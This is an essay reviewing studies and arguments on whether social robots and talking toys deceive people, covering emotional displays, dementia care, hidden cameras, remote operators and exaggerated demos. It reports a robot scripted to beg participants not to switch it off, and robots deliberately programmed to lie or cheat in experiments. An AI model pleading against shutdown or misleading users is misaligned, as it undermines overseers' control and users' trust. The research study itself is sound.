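Acting "as if" is the easiest of the four to observe, so researchers often use it as a stand-in for the others. An article in The Conversation by a robotics researcher describes the classic demonstration, which used computers rather than robots. In the mid-1990s, researchers at Stanford had people spend a few minutes with a computer that behaved socially and then asked for their opinion of it. Some answered on that computer and others on a second one across the room. Those who used the second computer were far more critical. People seemed unwilling to criticize the first computer directly, as if that might hurt its feelings, though it is hard to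 imagine that many of them believed it had any.

The same researcher has noticed that few people think robots are human, but that people tend to defer to them as they would to a person.

A well-known experiment by Horstmann and colleagues (2018) has the same ambiguity. After people had spent some time with the humanoid robot Nao, the researchers asked them to switch it off, and in some cases the robot begged them not to. Some people left it on. Several beliefs could explain this behaviour. A participant might have felt sorry for the robot, been too surprised to act, or thought the researchers wanted her to do as the robot asked.

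Some writers count such reactions as a kind of deception. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of experiments on human–robot interaction (HRI) by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, describes Henrik Sætra's distinction between full and partial deception. Someone is fully deceived if she believes that a robot is something other than a machine, and partially deceived if she knows what it is but subconsciously reacts to it as real. Carson, who holds that deception requires a false belief, would not count the partial kind, and the defenders of performance would say that such reactions need no false belief. Whether or not these reactions count as deception, a study showing that people are polite to a robot does not show that they think it has feelings.

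### A month with Pepper

Few studies have directly tested whether a robot's displays of emotion deceive people. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, by Anouk van Maris and colleagues, reports one that lasted longer than most experiments with robots. The researchers recruited 17 residents of two British retirement villages to meet Pepper, a humanoid robot, twice a week for four weeks. At each session Pepper talked for five to eight minutes about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient World or their modern successors, and occasionally asked a question, such as whether the person had been to Greece. An experimenter out of sight prompted each line because speech recognition wasn't reliable enough.

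In the emotional condition, Pepper used its voice, head and arms to express feelings that suited its words. When it was "happy" it spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger movements, and when it was "sad" it did the opposite. In the neutral condition it did neither. Ten people had four sessions of each kind, some starting with the emotional Pepper and some with the neutral one. Another four, the control group, had eight neutral sessions. The researchers left out two people who scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of cognitive function, and one who did not finish. The remaining 14 were aged 61 to 90.

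The researchers measured deception indirectly, reasoning that if people found the emotional Pepper more intelligent, or more of a social being, its behaviour might be deceiving them. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about how far they accepted the robot and how they perceived it after the fourth and eighth sessions, and again at a final meeting without Pepper. To measure attachment, the researchers adapted nine statements from a questionnaire about how attached people are to consumer products.

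The main comparison produced one difference. The ten people who had met the emotional Pepper gave it higher scores for "social presence" than the four who had not. The p-value was 0.046, which means that if the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would turn up a little less than one time in 20. But the questionnaires covered 13 such qualities. If the 13 were independent of one another, there would be about an even chance of at least one false alarm among them. (They are probably not independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

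A better test is to compare each person's ratings of the two versions, since all ten had met both. They rated the emotional Pepper and the neutral Pepper much the same on every scale.

Attachment was mostly low to medium and didn't grow over the month. Two people, both among the ten, were highly attached at the first measurement and stayed that way. People who were more attached tended to see Pepper as more humanlike, although we can't tell from the study which came first. The ten also agreed more strongly than the control group with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". This doesn't show that they were deceived, since someone can have feelings for an old car without thinking the car has feelings for them.

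At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 participants thought so, and all three found it acceptable because they felt the robot would otherwise have been too machinelike to be pleasant company. Most of the others said no because they had stayed aware that it was a machine. One of them explained, "I realize it is a machine, therefore I do not find it deceptive."

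The three who said yes may not have been fooled either. They had just heard a definition according to which a robot deceives users when it displays emotions that may give them a wrong idea of its abilities. One answered, "I guess it was deceptive, as it showed some form of emotions." This participant seems to have been applying the definition and may never have believed that the emotions were real.

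### Two villages and a set of subtitles

The doctoral thesis that grew out of this work gives more reason to doubt the difference in social presence. Van Maris (2021) explains in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots* that all four members of the control group came from one village and the other ten participants came from the second. The first village had supplied too few people for a comparison of its own, so they became the control group. Any other difference between the villages could therefore have produced the result.

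Pepper had subtitles only in the second village, where the tablet on its chest showed its words as it spoke. In the first village, people had trouble understanding Pepper even though it was loud enough, and several blamed their own hearing. In an initial set of transcripts, people asked Pepper to repeat itself 15 times without subtitles and once with them. Someone who can't follow what a robot is saying is unlikely to feel she has company, so the subtitles might explain the whole difference between the villages.

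The subtitles might also have hidden a real effect. People who had them watched the tablet and sometimes answered a question before Pepper had finished asking it. If they were reading, they may have missed the drooping chin and sad voice that were supposed to deceive them.

Van Maris also tried measures other than questionnaires. Heart-rate readings were mostly in the normal range for calm people, and skin sensors gave values too strange to use. The pitch or loudness of a few people's voices changed with Pepper's behaviour, but in no consistent way. Coders began to analyse the videos and found people reacting to the content, for example laughing when they guessed the length of the Great Wall of China wrongly. Even perfect recordings would not have shown what people believed, because a person's heart can also race at a film they know is fiction.

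The study asked whether Pepper could communicate happiness and sadness, but not whether it had feelings. The average answers were about 2.7 and 2.5 on a scale from one to five, and the emotional displays made no significant difference. An actor can communicate sadness without being sad, so someone could have answered five while knowing exactly what Pepper was.

Van Maris concludes that deception may have occurred at a low level, and that there is no agreed way to measure it. The second conclusion seems right, and it makes the first hard to support. The interviews are probably the best evidence in the study, and they suggest that most participants knew they were dealing with a machine and said so. But these participants were less likely to be deceived than, for example, a widower who spends every evening with a robot that asks about his day. Pepper talked to them about monuments, not about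 themselves, its emotions were deliberately mild, and 13 of the 14 had partners and said they were not lonely.

### Sixteen experiments

Other studies don't fill the gap. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023, which they selected from 439 records. They included only experiments in which researchers had deliberately programmed a robot to deceive people and had described its behaviour as deceptive. This keeps the review focused but leaves out most of what critics of companion robots object to, since the makers of furry robots that whimper seldom describe them as deceptive. The review also leaves out the experiments by Horstmann and colleagues, and the others on children and emergencies that people often cite in this debate.

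The review's total of 2,663 participants includes 1,565 from a single study. Two of its entries seem to describe the same 14 people from the retirement villages. Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, and they did not pool the results because the studies measured such different things.

In several of the experiments, the robot misled people about the outside world. One robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole and secretly adjusted who won, and the 24 students who played had trouble telling when it was being honest. They were fooled, but a robot can fool people this way without their having any opinion about its inner life.

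Katie Winkle and colleagues tested this more directly in two studies of robots that encouraged people to exercise, with 92 and 121 participants. One robot told people that it was pleased and excited to work with them, another claimed to share their preferences about exercise, and a third made no social remarks. Most participants said that the robot either had not deceived them or had deceived them acceptably. Those who saw no deception often said this was because the robot was only a machine. But people did significantly more repetitions for the robots that talked like a person.

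A cheerful voice may motivate people whether or not they think the speaker is cheerful. Exercise videos rely on the same effect, even though the instructor recorded them years ago. This explanation is at least as likely as the one a critic could offer, that these people were more taken in than they admitted.

Elaine Short and colleagues had 73 students play rock-paper-scissors with a robot that sometimes cheated. When it changed its hand after seeing theirs, they tended to call this cheating and to describe the robot with active verbs, as though it had decided to win. When it made the right gesture but announced the wrong result, they usually thought it had malfunctioned. So whether people credit a robot with intentions depends on what it does. It is less clear whether the students who described cheating held a false belief, since people also say that a chess program wants their queen. In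 another of the experiments, older adults rated a robot's feedback as more "conscious" than feedback from a screen. They may have meant this literally, or "conscious" may have been the closest word on the form to what they meant.

The review therefore gives little support to either side of the argument about feelings, but it does show that robots can mislead ordinary adults, mostly about other things.

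### Overrating what a robot can do

The strongest evidence that adults are taken in concerns robots' competence and knowledge. In a driving simulation by Kantwon Rogers and colleagues, which Esposito and colleagues include, a robotic assistant lied to drivers about police on the road. Nine of the 20 in-person participants followed its advice about their speed, as did 31% of the 341 online participants. The in-person participants explained that the robot seemed to know more about the situation than they did.

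Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a room, then staged an emergency by filling the corridor with artificial smoke and setting off an alarm. People followed the robot towards an exit they had no reason to prefer, including some who had watched it make mistakes on the way in. They seem to have overrated its competence, though they may only have been acting as if it were competent. In a smoky corridor, a robot with a lit sign may be the only guidance available, and someone may follow it without having decided that it is reliable.

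People often lose this kind of overconfidence through experience, but only about abilities they get to test. Several of the children in a recent study of talking toys lost patience within one session, and one said, "Yeah, this thing does not work." A child finds out in minutes whether a toy can tell a story, but her parents may never find out whether a robot would notice that she had stopped breathing unless it actually happens.

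People can also underestimate a robot. In another experiment in the review, a robot moved slowly and then, without warning, much faster. The 20 people who faced it felt that it had outwitted them, because they had assumed its earlier speed was its limit.

None of these people mistook a robot for a person or an animal. The sceptic is right that hardly anyone does, but this doesn't support her case here, because a driver can know what a machine is and still be badly wrong about what information it has.

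### People with dementia

Van Maris and colleagues excluded two recruits because of their low cognitive scores. There were good reasons to exclude them, including doubts about whether they could give informed consent, but they were among the most interesting recruits for this question. If researchers studying deception regularly exclude such people, they will tend to find that nobody is deceived.

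In an earlier study that used similar questionnaires, people with mild cognitive impairment gave higher scores than the villagers on nearly every measure. Van Maris and colleagues treat this only as a reason to investigate further. They are right to be cautious, because the earlier study used an animal-like robot in a different setting.

The clearest evidence of outright belief comes from the doll therapy that Sharkey and Sharkey describe. A patient who feeds a doll could be playing a game or following an old habit. It is harder to explain her giving up her bed to the doll in that way, because she loses sleep and continues even when nobody is watching. People sometimes make sacrifices to keep up a pretence, but the more they give up, the stronger the evidence of belief.

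If a doll that can't move or make a sound can pass for a baby, then a robot seal that cries when someone strokes it can pass for an animal, so present robots can already deceive people. The Irish nursing home staff who described residents taking robot pets for real ones were reporting quite an ordinary mistake.

The dolls are a problem for the critic's argument too. If the illusion needs no sensors or motors, perhaps Paro's cry adds nothing, and the residents who think it is alive would think the same of a stuffed seal. To show that the robot's behaviour is to blame, the critic would have to compare Paro switched on with Paro switched off. It is quite possible that movement makes the belief more common or longer-lasting, but we can't learn that from the doll cases.

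Some nursing home residents certainly take robots for living animals, but it is also hard to say how many people with dementia do. A resident may know at breakfast that the seal is a machine and worry by lunchtime that it is hungry, so the answer depends on when someone asks. How she treats it doesn't settle the matter either, as the Swedish homes showed. A single percentage for everyone from the newly diagnosed to people in the last stages of dementia would not mean much.

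### Children and toys that talk about themselves

It is hard to tell whether young children are taken in, because they often play pretend. A four-year-old who says that her bear is sad may believe it or may be making up a story, and she may see little need to distinguish the two.

Kahn and colleagues (2012) interviewed children and teenagers who had just spent time with Robovie, a humanoid robot. During the session, a researcher told Robovie to go into a closet, and it protested. Many of the children said afterwards that it had feelings and could be their friend, but they also thought people could buy and sell it. Unlike most such studies, this one asked participants what they believed. But hidden operators were controlling Robovie, so it held a far better conversation than any robot then on sale. The children might not have drawn the same conclusions about a toy of that period.

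Mattel's talking doll Hello Barbie picked its replies from more than 8,000 recorded lines, and somebody at the company could have read them all. Toys with language models can now compose their replies during a conversation, including what they tell children about themselves.

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 try three such toys made by Curio: Grem, Grok (a rocket) and Gabbo (a robot). The children wanted to know who the toys were. When asked about its birthday, Grok said it was 28 August and proposed a party. When one toy said its favourite number was seven because it was lucky, the three children playing with it squealed and a girl the researchers call Ivy hugged it. The toys also called one another friends.

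The toys talked as if they had birthdays, preferences and social lives, but they were more truthful about their bodies. Grem said that it couldn't draw, and told Ivy that it couldn't swim but would love to swim at a beautiful beach if it could. Gabbo said it had no phone number, which disappointed Ivy, who had wanted it to have one "so it can talk to us whenever they want".

It is hard to tell what the children made of this. Nina, another of the group, shook Grem and asked whether it was awake, and soon said it was broken. When a toy wouldn't play her a song, she banged it on the head and told it to wake up. Other children told a toy that it was under arrest, or cheered when it got a sum wrong. The rough treatment may not mean they thought the toys couldn't feel, since children also hit their brothers and sisters.

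Dangol and colleagues say that the children profiled the toys as social beings, and the questions about birthdays support this. But the questions don't show that the children believed the toys had feelings, which the sessions weren't designed to test. The adults had also suggested that children who didn't know what to say might introduce themselves to the toy. And the children belonged to a standing group that helps researchers design technology, so they were probably more used to discussing how gadgets work than most children given a talking toy.

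Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, worked with many more children, 76 pupils aged seven to nine in five elementary schools. Each child brought in a toy, photographed it, and described its job, its personality and how it should behave. A language model then spoke as that toy through a computer, with the photograph beside the conversation, so these were not strictly robots. The children generally wrote kind, helpful characters. They then questioned the characters, most often about who they were and what they knew, even though the children had just made them up.

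When a reply didn't fit, children usually corrected the toy or asked again. Few went back to change its settings, although they could do so at any time. This could mean that they thought of the toy as someone who would learn if they told it. Or it may just be how pretend play works, where a child says "no, you're the doctor" and carries on. Typing into a settings page would also spoil the game. (The teachers could make the toy give wrong answers on purpose, so that children would learn to doubt what AI told them, and this may have encouraged them to check up on it.)

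The evidence suggests that children of about six and over are curious and do a good deal of testing, but have no settled view about feelings. Xiao and colleagues describe research on how children use such toys as still limited, and neither study included anyone as young as the four-year-old whose toy says it loves her. Worries about literal belief are most plausible at that age, but these results can't be confidently applied to children that young.

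### A study that could settle it

To find out whether robots now on sale take people in, researchers would need to have people live with one for a couple of months. One group would get a companion robot as sold, another would get the same robot without its emotional sounds and phrases, and a third would get it permanently switched off, as a soft toy. The researchers would assign the versions by lot, so that they didn't give everyone in a village the same one.

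They would then have to measure the four things separately.

| What they want to know | How they could find out | What would not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she thinks it is alive | Ask whether it will grow, need food or die one day | She strokes it and talks to it |
| Whether she thinks it has feelings | Ask whether it is really sad or only pretending, then offer a small reward for shutting it in a dark cupboard overnight | She gives it a high score for "social presence" |
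| Whether she overrates its competence | Ask what it would do if she fell, then have someone stage a fall | She says that she likes or trusts it |
| Whether she is only acting as if | See whether she still comforts it after describing correctly what it is | She says that it is only a machine |

The cupboard test would need care. An owner might refuse the reward because shutting a robot away feels unkind, even if she doesn't think the robot would mind, so researchers would have to compare her refusal with what people do when the robot is switched off. It would be wrong to try the test on a woman with dementia who thinks her robot seal is alive. Researchers would do better to ask her gently, and to ask again on other days and at other times. Young children would need questions that let them say "pretend" without feeling they had spoiled something.

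An interviewer should ask the questions in a different room from Moflin. If people are polite about a computer in its presence, they may do the same with Moflin. The interviewer also shouldn't be the person who brought the robot. Van Maris suspected that some of the villagers said they would miss Pepper because they were speaking to its experimenter.

If one person in ten believed that the robot without emotional sounds had feelings, and one in five believed it of the robot as sold, the researchers would need about 200 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They should study ordinary adults, young children and people with dementia separately, which brings the total to about 1,800 people.

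If adults were no more likely to think the ordinary robot had feelings than the switched-off one, the sceptic would be right about adults, at least for that robot. If children said that both were sad, the robot's behaviour would not be what misled them, and toyshops would be as much to blame as robot companies. The strongest evidence for Sharkey and Sharkey's view would be that emotional sounds made people more likely to think the robot had feelings, particularly if those people then gave up something for its sake.

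The two sides should also agree beforehand on how many people count as "hardly anyone". One owner in 50 might sound like hardly anyone, but among the first 20,000 Moflins that would be 400 owners.

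## Whether hidden cameras, remote operators and exaggerated claims count

An owner who doesn't think her robot has feelings may still not know that it has a camera, where the video goes, or that a stranger in another city is moving its arms. A roboticist could miss the same things in someone else's house. The machine doesn't have to be advanced either, since a company could hide a camera in a teddy bear.

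If hidden cameras, remote operators and exaggerated claims count as robot deception, then robot deception is clearly a present problem. A sceptic would say they don't count, because companies misled their customers long before robots existed, and in these cases the robot is only the means.

### A robot that looks away

Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, predict that home robots will cause data, boundary and social privacy problems. Grossman (2018), in *Block that metaphor*, explains the last two, which are less familiar. A boundary problem arises when a robot has an ability, such as thermal sensing, that people don't know about and so don't guard against. A social problem arises when designers use our expectations of other people to get us to disclose more than we would if we understood the situation.

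Danaher takes an example from Kaminski's group in which a robot averts its eyes while a concealed camera keeps recording. Suppose a man comes out of the shower and his home robot turns its head away. If a guest did this, he could be fairly sure that the guest had stopped looking. But the robot's eyes may be decorative, and its camera may be in its chest. He might have shut the door if the robot had kept facing him.

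This is dishonest anthropomorphism. Kaminski and colleagues propose "honest anthropomorphism" as one of five design principles, and it is the only one specifically about machines that look or act like living things. The other four would apply equally to a doorbell camera: collecting little data, stating its purpose, limiting its use, and giving people continuing feedback and a say.

Two members of the group, Rueben and Smart (2016), had already suggested that honesty might involve transparency, which they define as agreement between what a robot expresses and what is going on inside it. An engineer can check this for a camera by seeing whether the video stops when the robot's eyes turn away. Checking it for affection would require settling what, if anything, has to be going on inside the robot, which Turkle and Danaher dispute. This difference may be why people who disagree about whimpering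 robots tend to agree about hidden cameras.

Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, develop the idea into a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms it can cause, meant for engineers and regulators. In Danaher's summary of their concern, human-like features automatically lead us to expect human-like abilities, and a robot can easily violate those expectations, for example by seeing in infrared. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans.

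Windl (2024) likewise notes that a humanoid appearance can lead people to underestimate a robot, because they compare it with a person. Researchers' vocabulary may also contribute. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) warns that when researchers talk about a robot's "eyes", participants may not realise that it is recording them.

A robot can also make people feel watched when nobody is watching. In *Peeping HALs*, Calo (2010) argues that a machine with social features can intrude on someone's solitude without collecting any information, because people react to it as if somebody were present. Painted eyes on a robot may therefore have this effect, while a robot that looks away makes a person feel alone even if somebody is watching.

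A plain robot vacuum with an undisclosed camera is harder to classify. Danaher's definition requires a signal that breaks an expectation, but the vacuum has no eyes to avert, and it isn't obvious that a plastic disc signals anything about whether it has a camera. Carson's definition also wouldn't cover the case if the owner had never thought about cameras.

### The consumer-protection test

Consumer law deals with the vacuum more easily. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) argues that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should use its existing powers to take the lead in regulating consumer robots. The FTC considers a material "representation, omission or practice" deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to her detriment.

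A practice can count as deceptive under this test even if nobody intended to deceive and nobody has yet been fooled. The test also covers omissions, which can include a company's failure to mention a camera. But the matter must be material and the consumer must stand to lose by it, so many small pretences that Sharkey and Sharkey would call deception would not count. Hartzog accepts that the law tolerates some sales talk.

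Hartzog draws on some old advertising cases. In a Volvo commercial, a monster truck crushed every car in a row except the Volvo, but someone had reinforced the Volvo's frame and weakened the other cars' roof supports. Campbell's put marbles at the bottom of a bowl to make its soup seem to contain more vegetables. Hartzog sees a similar problem in promotional videos that speed up a robot's movements or show features it doesn't have yet. A start-up called Robotbase raised money with a video in which its "Personal Robot" understood speech far better than the real robot could. The company's chief executive told a reporter that the video was "not an actual demonstration" but showed what customers would get by the end of the year.

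Some robots that seem to act by themselves are operated by a hidden person, which researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz setup. The studies with Pepper and Robovie both used this setup. Jacqueline Kory Westlund and Cynthia Breazeal, whom Hartzog cites, point out that people may tell such a robot things they would not tell a person, without realising that a person is listening. Hartzog asks when a company that uses this setup with its customers commits a deceptive trade practice, but doesn't give a precise answer.

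The FTC has acted against disguised data collection before, charging several companies over software that showed computer users a fake registration page to obtain their personal details. A talking toy would be doing much the same if it asked a child for her full name and address as part of a game and passed the answers to a marketing department.

### What some companies have done

The best-known case of leaked images from a home robot involves test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that the machines had photographed people in their homes, including young children and someone on the toilet. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), contractors labelled the pictures to help train future software, and some of the pictures ended up in social media groups. iRobot said the people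 pictured had agreed to the data collection.

The test households therefore knew that the robots were collecting images, which makes this a poor example of a hidden camera. They probably didn't expect strangers to look at the pictures one by one, let alone post them. Some testers later told the magazine that they felt misled. Rosero and colleagues regard this as a failure of disclosure despite the agreement, and they expect long user agreements to cause more such failures. The leak itself was a breach of confidence by people who handled the data, not a deception by the robot or even through it.

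In October 2024 Tesla showed its humanoid robot Optimus at an event near Los Angeles, where several of the robots served drinks and chatted with guests. People were helping to operate them remotely. Tesla did not make this plain in its presentation, though at least one robot told a guest who asked that a human was assisting it, and the press reported the assistance within days. Some guests guessed, but anyone who saw only a short clip could easily have concluded that Optimus could already hold a conversation and tend a bar. This mistake might have harmed an investor who relied on the clip more than a guest who got her drink, and that difference is relevant to the FTC's requirement of detriment.

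Such shows have a long history. Unimate, an early industrial robot, once astonished an audience with a display of music and hospitality, although it had no sensors and could only repeat movements programmed in advance.

Remote operators have since become part of a product for the home. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, and disclosed that one of its staff could take control, with the owner's agreement, for chores the robot had not learned. A buyer who has read this isn't deceived, but her babysitter may be, and so may a child who thinks NEO is folding the towels by itself. 1X tells buyers about the operators at the point of sale, but the robot's cameras can film anyone who enters the home.

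Hanson Robotics' Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face, is mainly a case of exaggeration. In 2017 the company's founder, David Hanson, told a television audience that Sophia was "basically alive", and later that year Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted Sophia citizenship. People had written some of Sophia's lines in advance. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, publicly acknowledged that Sophia did not have human-level intelligence and that some people thought it did. Most researchers and technology reporters were not fooled, but a viewer who saw only the interview had little reason to doubt Hanson's claim.

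Sophia's scripted answers fit Danaher's definition, which requires the robot to use the misleading signal. They misled viewers, who took them as evidence that the robot could think of something to say. Hanson's remark does not fit the definition, because it was his own claim about his product and would have been just as false if the robot had not been there.

### Whether a robot can betray someone

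Danaher thinks that concealment by a companion robot is worse than the same concealment by a phone, and that "betrayal" is the right word for it. He borrows from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as buying something from a shop, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. The argument goes like this:

1. A shared history, a sense of belonging and shared meaning hold thick relations together. These relations carry duties of loyalty that thin ones lack.

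2. Some people can have a thick relation with a companion robot. Companies sell robots for this role, and a robot can share in someone's days, react to her and laugh with her.

3. To betray someone is to give her good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant. People often do this by appearing loyal while working against her with a third party.

4. A companion robot that secretly records its owner for a company does the same.

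5. So the concealment is a betrayal, and it should take more to justify it than it would in a thin relation.

Danaher doesn't apply the argument to a robot that makes coffee in a café, and presumably wouldn't apply it to most vacuum cleaners. He also considers whether a manufacturer could claim that the robot owes its loyalty to the company. He rejects this because the user shares experiences with the robot, while the company is not part of their relationship.

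Most critics will reject premise 2. Friends have to be able to care about each other, and perhaps to be honest about their lives, as Coggins argues. If a robot can do neither, the owner had no friendship for it to betray. Danaher replies with his ethical behaviourism. He adds that critics such as Turkle, who think a robot's affection is always fake, can't easily explain why spying by a companion robot should be especially bad, since on their view there was never a real relationship to damage.

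They may have a better explanation than he allows. Suppose a man befriends a political activist to report on her to the police. He never cared about her, so in one sense they were not friends, but she will surely feel betrayed when she finds out, and most people would say she was right. He betrayed her by inviting her trust and using it against her. A company that advertises a robot as a companion also invites trust. If it then uses the robot to spy on its owner, Turkle can say that the company has betrayed the owner, without supposing that the robot was ever a friend.

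Under this version the robot is not the betrayer, because unlike the informer it probably could not choose whether to be loyal. Danaher also mentions giving robots or their makers the kind of duty that a lawyer owes a client, which would avoid the question of friendship. He thinks this would protect too few people unless the law extended such duties well beyond the professions that have them now.

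None of the four cases above involves a close companion, so none clearly fits what Danaher has in mind. The nearest real case may come from research described by Hartzog, in which children become attached to remotely controlled robots and tell them secrets they would keep from parents and teachers. Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023) warn in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior* that designers could exploit such one-sided bonds, as some websites steer people into buying things they did not intend to buy.

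### What people think of it

Rosero and colleagues tested whether the public shares these judgements. They recruited 507 people online, gave each person one of three short stories written to match Danaher's three forms of deception, and kept 498 responses after screening. In one story, a medical robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died three years ago. In another, Alex rents a house where a cleaning robot is secretly recording video. In the last, a robot carrying a couch in a home goods shop complains that it will be sore tomorrow, and a worker, Anita, tells it to stop and finds someone else to help her.

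| Story | Said the robot's behaviour was deceptive | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Named no deceiver except the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 55% | 62 | 23 | 79% |
| Secret recording | 73% | 78 | −75 | 20% |
| Complaint about soreness | 55% | 60 | −39 | 75% |

People judged the secret recording much more harshly than the other two, which agrees with Danaher's ranking. But more than half also called the complaint about soreness deceptive, and participants on average disapproved of it. Danaher would first want to know whether the rest of the robot's behaviour contradicted the complaint, but most participants judged it without knowing that.

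The stories differ in too many ways to conclude that the form of deception caused the difference in ratings. The lie spares Maria pain, while the complaint leaves another worker carrying a couch, so people may have been reacting to who benefited or was harmed. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios varied in other ways and that reading a story can't replace meeting a real robot.

To satisfy the sceptic, the study would also need to compare the robot with an ordinary hidden camera. Alex's robot cleans the house and records, but it doesn't avert its eyes or make friends with anyone. Guests would probably be just as angry about a camera in the smoke alarm. If so, we learn from the result what people think of being filmed in a rented house, but very little about robots.

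When Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had behaved deceptively, 111 of the 161 people who read about the recording named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. The story never said who had set the robot to record. Most readers apparently asked whose motives the robot was serving, which is Danaher's Cyrano question, and chose the person with the most to gain from watching the guests.

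They did this much less often when the robot talked. In the couch story, researchers had put the robot in the shop and given it conversation topics that would help it bond with the staff. Three-quarters of the readers still named no deceiver except the robot. Of the others, 21 named the programmer or creator, 17 named Anita or her co-workers, and one named the researchers.

The question was about who else had been deceptive, which isn't quite the same as who was to blame, but a company might still find this pattern convenient. Rosero and colleagues relate it to work by Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast, who argue that people in power often prefer to do harm through an intermediary because it deflects blame. In one of their experiments, students who received harsh feedback while studying for an exam blamed the source less if they thought it was a program somebody had set up beforehand than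 if they thought a person was answering live.

### Whether the robot is only the instrument

The sceptic can accept almost all of this. She would say that iRobot had a problem with contractors and consent forms, that Tesla put on a flattering demonstration, and that Hanson talked up his product. On her view, "robot deception" is the wrong name for these cases, just as "soup deception" would be the wrong name for the Campbell's advertisement, and regulators know how to deal with them.

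One way to test her reply is to replace the robot with another device and see how much of the deception remains. Pictures taken by a phone could have leaked in the same way. The Roomba made the intrusion easier because it could drive itself into the bathroom, but the failure to explain who would see the pictures had little to do with robots, so the sceptic is mostly right about this case.

The robot that looks away gives a different result, because a phone on a shelf can't turn its head politely and mislead the man that way. The company still does the deceiving, but it uses people's response to bodies and faces to do it. Hartzog takes a similar middle position. He says that in many ways robots raise nothing new for consumer protection, since people can use them for familiar kinds of fraud. But he also cites Calo's argument that robots strain existing rules, partly because they can cause physical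 harm and partly because they feel to us like social actors.

Optimus and Sophia both help create a false impression, and that impression is about the robots themselves. People misjudged Optimus because they had watched it pour a drink, which is more persuasive than reading a brochure. The car in the Volvo commercial played the same two roles, so the sceptic could fairly say that a staged car crash and a staged bartender should fall under the same rule. She would then have to admit that the rule applies to robots on show today.

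Her reply is about how to classify these cases, not whether they happen. It somewhat undermines the claim that deception belongs to future robots, because a company can already mislead people through a vacuum cleaner, without a robot as advanced as Ava. Her reply does help with the remedy. If the deceiver is a company, someone can question its staff, read its contracts and fine it, which would be much harder if the robot were the only suspect.

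It can still be hard to tell who is responsible. A home robot may serve its owner, its manufacturer, a firm that labels images and a remote operator at the same time. A manufacturer that designs a robot to appear to look away while it records deceives people no matter who buys it. If the manufacturer explains the camera clearly but the owner of a rented house doesn't tell her guests about it, she is mainly at fault. When a remote operator listens to a child who thinks she is talking to a machine, either the company or the parents could have told the child, but each may have assumed that the other would.

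## Whether the harm is large enough to matter now

Who should have told the child about the remote operator matters only if she stood to lose something by not knowing. A sceptic can concede that robots now on sale deceive people and still argue that the effects are too small to deserve attention. The sceptic could point out that people also cry at films and grow fond of their cars, and nobody proposes a law about it.

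Critics allege five main harms: less human care for people who get a robot instead, misplaced trust, manipulated purchases, distress at losing the robot, and weaker trust in society. A harm is documented if someone has observed it in people using real robots. It is indirectly supported if the evidence comes from laboratory tasks or other products, and speculative if it rests on argument alone.

### Less human company

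Robert and Linda Sparrow feared that robots would take human contact away from older people. In *The Paro seal robot*, Sharkey and Wood summarise the Sparrows' argument that even a floor-cleaning robot could deprive a resident of her conversations with the cleaner. Sharkey and Sharkey add that relatives might visit less if they think a robot pet is meeting the resident's needs.

This harm is still speculative, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Sharkey and Wood describe a study, co-written by Sherry Turkle, in which group sessions with Paro led to more social interaction among 23 nursing home residents when the robot was switched on. In a later trial with 40 retirement home residents, those who had sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who went on bus trips or played bingo. They also talked to each other more when Paro was there than when the home's dog was.

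A staff member led those sessions, though, and Sharkey and Wood say it is unclear what would happen if someone were left alone with the robot. Any loss of care would also show up in staffing and family visits over several years, which short trials don't measure.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* tested the robot for a month with 85 people with dementia in six homes. When residents had it three times a week, the burden on their carers fell by a statistically significant amount, but the improvement in the residents' symptoms was just short of significance. The result is good news for tired staff, but a manager could also cite it to justify cutting a shift.

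Children who spend too long with robots might form weaker attachments to people, or come to prefer a friend who always agrees with them. Sharkey and Sharkey call these risks "inevitably speculative", because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that left babies with robots. They rely instead on studies of Romanian orphanages and of infant monkeys raised with wire or cloth "mothers".

Those orphans and monkeys had almost nobody, whereas a child with a talking toy usually has a family and a school. The studies indirectly support the claim that robots should not raise babies, but they provide very little evidence about whether an hour's play with a talking toy after school is harmful.

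### Misplaced trust and manipulated purchases

People follow robots' bad advice in experiments. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) mentions one in which a robot got people to pour orange juice over a plant, and another in which people disclosed intimate information after a robot told them its own "secrets". Misplaced trust in robots is therefore well documented, but the evidence that it causes harm is only indirect, because the experimenters made sure that no serious harm could result. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a patient skipped her medicine because a companion robot told her to.

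The evidence on purchases is also indirect. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot over five months at a day-care centre. They also cite a warning from the roboticist Matthias Scheutz that companies could exploit such bonds to sell things. Berzuk and colleagues cite research linking one-sided relationships, such as those people form with celebrities, to impulse buying. Each step from bonding to buying is plausible, but none of this evidence shows that a companion robot has persuaded its owner to buy something she regretted.

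### When someone takes the robot away

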